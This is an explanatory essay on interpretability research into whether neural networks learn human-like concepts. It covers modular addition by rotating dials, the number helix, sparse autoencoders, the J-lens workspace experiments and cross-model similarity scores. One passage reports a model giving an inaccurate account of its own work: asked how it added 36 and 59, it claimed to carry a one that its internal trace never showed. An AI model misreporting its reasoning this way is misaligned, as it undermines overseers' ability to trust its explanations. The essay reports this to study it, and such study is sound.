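Kepler's ellipses are human concepts too, so a network can lack Newton's law and still have human-like representations. As with Othello, researchers who looked only for the concept they considered fundamental could have missed a familiar one. But Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from probes. They did not edit the network's representation of the ellipse to see whether its predictions changed, or repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of whether a network can learn forces from a few examples.

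The networks that were given more of the past also made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. This is a problem for a simple version of the convergence argument, since the more accurate networks learned the shallower concept. Huh and colleagues could reply that predicting orbits is only one task, and that a network that also had to predict pendulums and cannonballs would benefit from learning Newton's law. The result is unusually good evidence for the partial-overlap view, because the researchers changed one constraint, the length of the visible past, and the network's concepts changed in a way that makes sense given that constraint.

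### Addition on a circle

Arithmetic is another good test, because nearly everyone learns the same method of adding at school. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a small transformer that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. On this clock, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network received the numbers as 113 arbitrary symbols, so it could learn only from the sums that 38 comes after 37. It trained on 30% of the possible sums. At first it only memorised them, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get nearly all the others right as well.

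Its method is to turn numbers into angles. The network has five dials that turn at different speeds. On a dial with speed k, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × k × a / 113, ignoring whole turns. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. The sum 100 + 50 works as follows on the dial with speed 14:

1. The number 100 sits at A = 140.2° and the number 50 at B = 70.1°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.768 and 0.640 for A, and 0.341 and 0.940 for B.
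2. It combines these using two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = −0.262 − 0.602 = −0.864

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.218 − 0.722 = −0.504

3. These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, which is where the number 37 sits on this dial.
4. The network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and 210.3°. The right answer gets the maximum score of 1.

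One dial is not enough, because 45 sits only about 3° from 37 on it and scores nearly as well. The network therefore adds the scores from all five dials. If the dials count equally, the totals for three possible answers are as follows.

| Answer | Speed 14 | Speed 35 | Speed 41 | Speed 42 | Speed 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
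| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

There is strong evidence that the network works this way. A formula made only of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five speeds from the network, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but it performed slightly better when they deleted all the other speeds instead.

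People can understand this method, and its ingredients are familiar. Anyone who works out that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock is adding on a circle. But hardly anybody would use five circles at once, or multiply cosines, to find that 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. In terms of the four senses of "human-like", the network has human concepts but uses them in a way that people don't.

Other networks have learned related methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image generator trained to add pictures of numbers also represented the numbers as repeating waves and combined them with the same trigonometric formulas. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn quite different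 mechanisms for the same sums.

### Addition in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B each represent a number partly by its position along a line and partly by its angles on four circles. The angles complete a full turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call the combined shape a helix. The models might have been expected to use the schoolbook method instead, since their training text includes many explanations of how to add.

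These dials suit numbers written in base ten. For the sum 36 + 59, the dial that turns once every 10 numbers has 36 at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, the position of every number that ends in 5. On the dial that turns once every 100 numbers, the answer is at 95 hundredths of a turn. The dial that turns once every 2 numbers shows whether the answer is odd or even.

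To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on one sum and copied its activity for the first number into a run on a different sum. This raised the score of the first sum's answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Copying only what the helix captured, which takes nine numbers to describe, raised it by 7.21. Copying nine numbers chosen by a standard statistical method to capture as much variation as possible raised it by 6.13. Deleting the helix harmed addition about as much as deleting the model's whole representation of the number. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, a check similar to Hewitt and Liang's random labels.

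The models probably represent something about numbers besides the helix, because the helix did worse than the nine statistically chosen numbers for multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by five and rounding down. Kantamneni and Tegmark also mention a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, who claim that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb in individual neurons rather than a single method. The two accounts might be compatible, because a large set of neurons that each respond to, say, sums ending in 5 could together behave like a dial.

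Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using a method related to sparse autoencoders. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the approximate size of the sum, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that it must end in 5. The model combined the two results near the end. If the estimate is in the low nineties, 95 is the closest number that ends in 5. The trace showed no sign of carrying a one from the units to the tens.

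When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. It apparently learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and separately learned to do them through training that rewarded the right answer. A person who added this way would normally know that they hadn't carried anything. The model has the human concept of carrying and can explain it correctly, but it didn't use that concept on this sum.

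## How much of a network's activity can be read as concepts

The probes of the Othello network did not show what else its layers contained, because a probe can only find what researchers look for. To measure how much of a layer people can read, researchers need a method that starts from the layer's activity and tries to account for all of it. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known attempt. In July 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of method, which lists the words that a language model is ready to use.

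### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activity vector h and computes a strength fᵢ for each entry in a dictionary. The decoder then tries to rebuild h from those strengths:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + aᵢ)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b

Here dᵢ is the direction that entry i stands for, with a length of 1, and eᵢ is the list of weights that the encoder uses to detect it. The numbers aᵢ and b are constants. Because of superposition, the dictionary usually has many times more entries than the layer has neurons. Training adjusts all these numbers, on a very large sample of recorded activity, to make the following loss as small as possible:

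L = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using dictionary entries, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild every vector by mixing thousands of entries, and no entry would need to mean anything on its own.

The sparsity penalty also has side effects. In the earlier two-neuron layer, the directions for dog, piano and rain were 120° apart, and an input with both a dog and a piano produced the activity (0.5, 0.87). An SAE can rebuild this activity from its dog and piano entries, or it could have a single entry in that direction, which someone might label "dog at a piano". With λ = 0.1, the losses are as follows.

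| Entries used | Strength of each | Error | Charge | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog and piano | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dog and piano | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| "Dog at a piano" | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Dog at a piano" | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets a lower loss by slightly underestimating how strongly each feature is present. Its loss is also much lower with a single entry for "dog at a piano", even though the network stores only "dog" and "piano". If dogs at pianos were common enough in the data, training would favour adding that entry to the dictionary. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty on activation strength and keep a fixed number of the strongest entries. This fixes the underestimation, but training still favours compound entries because each takes up one place instead of two.

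To label an entry, researchers collect the passages where its strength is highest and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. They can check the label by asking another model to predict, from the label alone, which new passages will activate the entry. As with probes, an accurate label doesn't guarantee that the network uses what the entry tracks, so researchers test whether the entry affects behaviour by steering with it. They add a multiple of its direction to the activity while the network runs, replacing h with h + αdᵢ, and see whether the output changes as the label suggests.

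### Dictionaries for large models

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method worked on a commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes at one step. These entries accounted for at least 65% of the variance (the squared spread around the average) in the layer's activity.

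Many of the entries were easy to read. One, the Golden Gate Bridge feature described earlier, responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE had learned only from text. When the researchers held this entry at ten times its highest normal strength, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge.

The dictionaries were far from complete, though. Claude could name every borough of London, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. About 65% of that dictionary's entries never activated in a test on ten million tokens, so a shortage of entries was not the only problem.

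In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured how much the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4 depend on the activity that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct. They trained an SAE with a dictionary of 16 million entries and replaced the activity of one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. This falls short of level four on Shi and colleagues' scale, because the replacement changed the model's behaviour.

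### Whether the entries are the network's own concepts

An SAE will produce a dictionary for any collection of vectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on untrained language models with random weights. In many settings, the automatic labels for the dictionary entries predicted new activity about as well as the labels for trained networks did. This can happen because even a random network passes on information about which word it received. An entry that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to label, even if the network doesn't represent the word's meaning.

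Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine baseline and measuring how abstract the entries are. Their result undermines a common argument for convergence, that networks must have human concepts because people can label so many of their features. The evidence from steering is unaffected, because a random network has learned nothing about the Golden Gate Bridge, so no entry could make it write about it.

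If an SAE recovered the network's own list of features, repeating the training should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs with 131,000 entries on the same part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting values. Only about 30% of the features were shared across runs. SAEs of the older type, which penalize strong activations, were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of entries active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activity, but not a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

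The entries an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved entries from large dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others could only replace entries that were already there. The researchers also trained an SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary, and found that an entry for Einstein was partly a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", the same kind of compound as "dog at a piano". The network may well have a concept of Einstein, but the entry doesn't show it, because training an SAE to use few entries at once can also produce such compounds.

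In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) studied what SAEs leave out. They subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from the original activity and tried to predict the remaining error from that activity. A weighted sum of the original activity predicted about half of the error and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones, whereas they should gradually have absorbed the error if it consisted only of rare features missing from the smaller dictionaries. Engels and colleagues found fewer missing features in the part of the error that they could not predict, and suggest that the SAE itself introduces some of it. The error therefore can't be read as a measure of how much alien content a network has, since some of it may not be content at all.

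*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), the paper that did most to change opinion in the field, tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activity was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that were absent from its training data. Probes that used a few SAE entries fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new kinds. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the information. The Google DeepMind team behind the paper decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

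This is stronger evidence against the dictionary than against human-like representations. Harmful intent is a human concept, and the probe found it easily, but the dictionary, which should have listed the model's concepts, represented it badly. Anyone judging the model by its dictionary would have underestimated how much human content it had.

### Replies and newer tools

Defenders of SAEs have answered some of these points. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the disagreement between dictionaries comes from how researchers train them. With suitable training choices, the average similarity of matching entries rose to 0.80 out of 1. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) accepts the negative results but draws a narrower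 lesson from them, that researchers should use a probe to detect a concept they already have in mind, such as harmful intent, and an SAE when they don't know what to look for.

That seems right, and finding unknown concepts is the use that matters here. But accepting the reply means giving up the idea that the dictionary is the network's own list of concepts.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) puts small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the network's activity without the entries outside it. A general entry such as "scientist" then continues to represent what it has in common with a specific entry such as "Einstein". Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku linked features from layer to layer to trace how the model added 36 and 59, but its researchers reported that the method gave them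 satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Some newer tools describe activity in whole sentences. In a natural-language autoencoder, one model writes a description of an activity vector and another tries to rebuild the vector from the text. These descriptions can express relationships that a list of labels can't. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the descriptions may also include details that the activity does not contain. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, still use SAEs, but say they are imperfect and may not divide the model's representations in the right places. Their own method does not require training a dictionary.

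### The words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the parts of a model's activity that make it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in one list changes when somebody slightly changes each number in another. Here the first list is the activity in the model's last layer, and the second is the activity h in an earlier layer. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues computed

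J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

where t is a position in a text and t′ is the same position or any later one. They averaged over positions and over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. Multiplying an activity vector by J estimates what it tends to contribute to the last layer, and the model's own output weights W turn that into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W · norm(Jh)

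where norm is a rescaling step that the model applies anyway. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

The averaging distinguishes a concept from its consequences in one text. For example, a small push along some direction might have the following effects in three texts.

| Text | Change in the score of "spider" | Change in the score of "eight" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A question about the number of legs | 0.4 | 0.9 |
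| A story set in a cellar | 0.6 | 0 |
| A list of unusual pets | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The push boosts "eight" more than "spider" in the question about legs, but it boosts "spider" more on average across all three texts, and "spider" is the better description of the direction.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of its layers the readouts were noise, but in the middle layers they often named something that was in neither the input nor the output. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout included "spider". When the researchers swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reports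 a similar readout from a much smaller open model, Gemma 3 4B, though for a single prompt and without an intervention.

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction. There are more directions than neurons, and a mixture of all of them could reproduce any activity, so Gurnee and colleagues allowed only a few at a time. In the middle layers, after about 25 word directions, adding another improved the match to the network's activity no more than adding a random direction. The J-space is the set of activity vectors that can be made from so few word directions. It works like an SAE whose dictionary and labels come ready-made from the model's vocabulary.

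In every layer measured, the J-space's short list of words accounted for at most 10% more of the variance in activity than an equally long list of random directions. By this measure, at least nine tenths of the activity lies outside what the model is ready to put into words.

### Spanish, French and what the model could do without

To find out what this small part does, the researchers gave the model Spanish passages without naming the language, and set it different tasks. While the model processed the question, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

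| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through, when it does | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

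Across eight passages, answers to explicit questions followed the exchange nearly every time, while continuations and the detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. The readouts contained "Spanish" about equally often in every task, so its presence in the J-space didn't show whether the model was using it.

The model therefore has at least two ways of using the fact that a passage is in Spanish. However, the researchers made the exchange only while the model processed the question. They left the activity from the passage itself unchanged, and the model may have used it to keep writing in Spanish. But it could have used the same activity to name the language, and it named French.

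Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with the rest of the model's activity. They recorded the activity for a concept such as soccer, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the remainder into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part had only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from some category and name it. Before it answered, they replaced one part of the activity for the chosen item with the same part for another item. Replacing the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the outside part, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. When they also prevented the outside part from changing the J-space in later layers, this small effect disappeared.

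Some of this is unsurprising. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so changing them should change that output. The spider result is more impressive because the model never outputs "spider", and the word affects the answer only through a further step.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at every token, across a band of middle layers, but spared any word that was already among the ten most likely next tokens. Even the strongest version of this ablation had little effect on the model's ability to answer multiple-choice exams, judge whether a sentence is grammatical, classify sentiment, or find answers in a passage. Accuracy on two-step questions, which the intact model nearly always got right, fell to almost zero. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia questions and sonnets fell well below that of Claude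 Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The ablation hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activity.

Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survived "automatic" and the ones that suffered "flexible". The distinction fits the Spanish example well, but it is less clear elsewhere. Answering a multiple-choice exam doesn't seem obviously more automatic than translating a sentence. The researchers admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as not needing it. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition.

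The exchanges also failed often. The researchers replaced one concept with another in prompts that asked for different facts about it, such as a country's capital or language. The expected new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. At normal strength, the exchange worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of "seven" may not line up with the token "seven".

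### Outside commentary and a replication

The paper takes its title from global workspace theory, an account of the human brain in which specialised systems do most processing unconsciously. A small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available for speech, planning and reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says Claude's internals have organised themselves in a way "reminiscent of our own minds".

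Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) assessed the comparison at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who developed a leading version of global workspace theory, so they know it well but have a stake in its success. They call the finding a landmark. Nobody had built a workspace into the model, and they suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to flexible processing, on which brains and machines converge. They also compare the model's false account of how it adds to the explanations people invent for their own actions.

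The paper also lists several differences between the J-space and the brain's workspace. The brain's workspace probably relies on dedicated cells with long connections, while the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. The brain sustains activity through loops, which a language model doesn't have within a single pass. The model also lacks a body and a lasting memory of events. People can hold three or four items in mind. The J-space had twenty-five active word directions, but many of those words are near-synonyms, so the count overstates its capacity. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the J-space held about six at a time, and only one or two in any one layer.

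This resemblance suggests that networks and people organise and use information in similar ways. It is little evidence that their concepts match, because a creature with alien concepts might also need somewhere to keep its intermediate results. But the comparison does remove one reason for alarm about the other nine tenths of the network's activity. People can't report most of what their brains do either, so having a large amount of unreportable activity isn't in itself inhuman.

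Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, focused his commentary on whether the workspace exists and set aside the comparison with the brain. He thinks the evidence for some shared store of intermediate results is overwhelming, and that the J-lens gives a useful but rough approximation of it. He and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

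| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
| --- | --- |
| Exchanging the item that the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Finding and exchanging intermediate concepts in prompts that mix languages | Replicated |
| Exchanging the intermediate step in two-step factual questions | Worked, but exchanging the final answer worked better |
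| Planning rhymes and multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step questions is the most troublesome. If the model really works out "France" before "Paris", swapping the countries should have a different effect from swapping the capitals. Perhaps the directions for "France" and "Paris" are so alike in Qwen that replacing one partly replaces the other. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and included too many such pairs. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this in Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. Nanda says the failures could be due to experimenter error or to Qwen being a weaker model. There is therefore some independent evidence that models other than Claude have a J-space, but much less evidence for its detailed properties.

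Nanda considers the J-lens about as useful as SAEs. He expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones, and the J-lens to need fewer resources and be easier to use. He also expects the J-lens to produce many false positives, so he would use it to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour and use other methods to confirm them.

### What the rest of the activity contains

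It does not follow that people can read a tenth of a language model, or that the other nine tenths are alien.

Variance measures how much activity moves, which is different from how much the movement matters. Suppose that a layer has two neurons. One switches between −10 and 10 to record whether the current line has an odd or an even number of characters, and the other switches between −1 and 1 to record whether the answer to a question is yes or no. The second neuron has only about 1% of the variance, but it determines the answer, because a later layer can multiply it by a larger weight. Something like this seems to happen in Claude's middle layers, where the next block of neurons amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. *J-Space* points out that variance doesn't measure the amount of information either. In the example, each neuron carries one bit, although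 their variances differ by a factor of 100.

The 10% figure also depends on the limit of about 25 single tokens. "Blackmail" isn't a single token in Claude's vocabulary, so the J-lens shows only "black" where the model plainly represents blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues built an experimental version that describes activity with whole phrases, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 it explained 31% of the variance. This isn't directly comparable to the 10%, because they first rescaled the activity so that all directions varied equally. Still, it suggests that at least part of what the J-lens misses can be expressed in ordinary language.

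Some of what lies outside the J-space is already known, and most of it is familiar. For example, when Claude continues a text with lines of even width, it has to track a human concept, the number of characters in the current line. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the width, the numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

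In another experiment, the researchers trained probes for programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, then removed the part of each probe that lay inside the J-space. The remaining parts still responded strongly to real examples. A sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list. Instructions to imagine that a sentence was in the past tense raised "past" in the J-space but barely moved the probe.

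SAEs give a wider, though less reliable, view. At most about 15% of the entries in Gurnee and colleagues' dictionaries aligned with the J-space, after they excluded entries that only trigger the next token. Entries outside it mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation, the variable in a loop that counts down, or the headings of an academic paper. These entries fit the partial-overlap view quite well, because they are regular features that help predict text and that people never needed to name but can understand once they are pointed out.

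This sample is biased towards familiar concepts, however. The labels come from people and from models trained on human text, and Heap and colleagues showed that such labels can easily fit a network that has learned nothing. Anything an SAE fails to reconstruct gets no label. Even inside the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found lists of words that made no sense to them, and they don't know whether these were noise, concepts without a one-token name, or something they didn't recognise. So present tools leave a good deal of the activity unread, as the opaque view predicts. None of these experiments has found an alien concept in the unread part, but they were not well suited to finding one.

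The J-lens has the strongest bias because it can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary. Chinese packs a lot of meaning into few characters, and Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". Nanda's group found these tokens in the readouts for puns, crossword clues and lines of verse that looked like prose. When the group steered Qwen away from them, the model recognised puns and rhymes less often. For instance, it replied to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" by describing the nutritional benefits of eggs. Nanda considers these results preliminary, since steering can also just damage a model. He suspects that English-language models have the same feature, but no single English token names it, so the J-lens would miss it there. The J-lens would also miss any concept that no language has a word for, whichever model it was used on.

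## Whether separately trained networks represent the world alike

Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks had identical outputs but very different neurons. The pair was unusual, and other researchers have compared hundreds of pairs of larger networks. They can't compare these networks neuron by neuron, because the fifth neuron in one doesn't necessarily correspond to the fifth in another, and layers often differ in size. Instead, they check whether two networks place the same items close together and the same items far apart.

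### Similarity scores

Suppose two networks, A and B, each represent six things, using one number for each thing. Each thing then has a position on a line, and the distance between two things is the difference between their numbers.

| | Cat | Dog | Wolf | Mop | Broom | Bucket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Network B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 9 |

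Both networks put the animals at one end and the cleaning equipment at the other, but B places the mop closer to the dog than to the bucket.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common:

score = average over all items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) is the set of the k items closest to i in network A. With k = 2, the neighbours are as follows.

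| Item | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, mop | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |
| Mop | broom, bucket | dog, cat | 0 |
| Broom | mop, bucket | bucket, mop | 2 |
| Bucket | broom, mop | broom, mop | 2 |

The networks share 9 of 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.75. Two unrelated arrangements would score 0.4 on average, because each item has only five possible neighbours. With k = 1, only the cat and the bucket have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, and the score falls to 0.33.

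RSA (representational similarity analysis) uses every pair of items. It ranks the 15 pairs from closest to farthest in each network and measures how well the two rankings correlate, which gives 0.62 here. CKA (centred kernel alignment) starts from a table of similarities for each network. The similarity of items i and j, written Kᵢⱼ in one network and Lᵢⱼ in the other, is the dot product of their activity vectors after subtracting the average vector. The score is

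CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

which gives 0.76. As Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, rotating or rescaling a network's whole space doesn't change its CKA score. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activity varies most, here the gap between animals and cleaning equipment. RSA gives the small distances as much say as the large ones.

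The same two networks therefore score anywhere from 0.33 to 0.76. A score means little unless we know what two unrelated networks and two closely related ones would score, and much of the dispute about convergence concerns these two reference points.

### Vision and language models grow more alike

Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 1,024 captioned photographs from Wikipedia, giving each photograph to a vision model and its caption to a language model. They calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score, with k = 10, between each layer of one model and each layer of the other, and reported the highest score.

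The score rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. It reached only 0.16, but unrelated models would score about 0.01. DINOv2 is a vision model that learned from photographs without labels or captions. Language models that were closer to it also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

Huh and colleagues had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict for this purpose because it also measures exactly how dissimilar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. This argument is reasonable, but they chose a different score after seeing that CKA showed little, so other people needed to check the trend.

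They also compared 78 vision models with each other on photographs of places. The models that solved the most of 19 classification tasks represented the photographs most similarly, and the weaker models varied more. This is the Anna Karenina scenario that Bosch and colleagues dispute.

### Scores that rise with size alone

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that bigger networks can get higher similarity scores even if their representations have nothing in common.

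One cause of high similarity scores is width, the number of neurons in a layer. In a very wide layer, the vectors of unrelated items are nearly at right angles, so each item is similar to almost nothing but itself. The tables of similarities between items are therefore alike for any two such layers, and their CKA is high. If two unrelated networks varied equally in every direction, their CKA would be about d/(n + d), where d is the number of neurons and n the number of items. On 1,024 items, layers of 768 neurons would score about 0.43 and layers of 4,096 neurons about 0.80. Real networks vary more in some directions than others, so the effect is smaller, but it still grows with width.

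The other cause is depth. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The best of 1,600 scores will usually be higher than the best of 144 just by chance. Larger language models tend to be both wider and deeper, so raw scores can rise with capability for reasons unrelated to what the models learned.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each photograph went with the wrong one, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and set the new zero point, τ, at the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. For a raw score s, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, if τ is 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20.

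They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on Huh and colleagues' 1,024 items, and checked how closely each score followed the language models' capability.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, another comparison of whole arrangements | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

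The mutual nearest-neighbour score hardly changed because its chance level, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the evidence for global convergence mostly disappears, but that networks do converge on which items are neighbours, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They found no agreement on distances, even among close neighbours.

A correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero, so the qualifier "mostly" matters. The result also concerns whether similarity increases with capability, and two models can have a fairly high calibrated CKA even if more capable pairs score no higher.

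### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues objected to the small number of items. A collection of 1,024 pictures may include only one sports car, so its nearest neighbours in both models might be a bus and a motorcycle. They kept the same 1,024 photographs and captions but searched for the neighbours of each in much larger collections.

With 15 million items, the score between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 using ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 using one.

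Some fall in the agreement score was inevitable, because ten neighbours are about 1% of the small collection but less than a millionth of the large one. Relative to chance, agreement rose from about 14 times the chance level to about 12,000 times. Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would agree fully in a collection of any size, and that models of the same kind come much closer to full agreement. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. One of these pairs was two sizes of OpenLLaMA, which one would expect to be alike. The comparison of DINOv2 with CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned images, is a better test because the two learned in different ways.

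These results also help answer whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is just noise, which Huh and colleagues left open. If noise explained the gap, two vision models should also have scored low.

When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. The models therefore group roughly the same items together, but differ in which they place closest. Poor captions don't seem to be the main cause of this difference. When the researchers replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words, the scores were higher but still fell as the collection grew.

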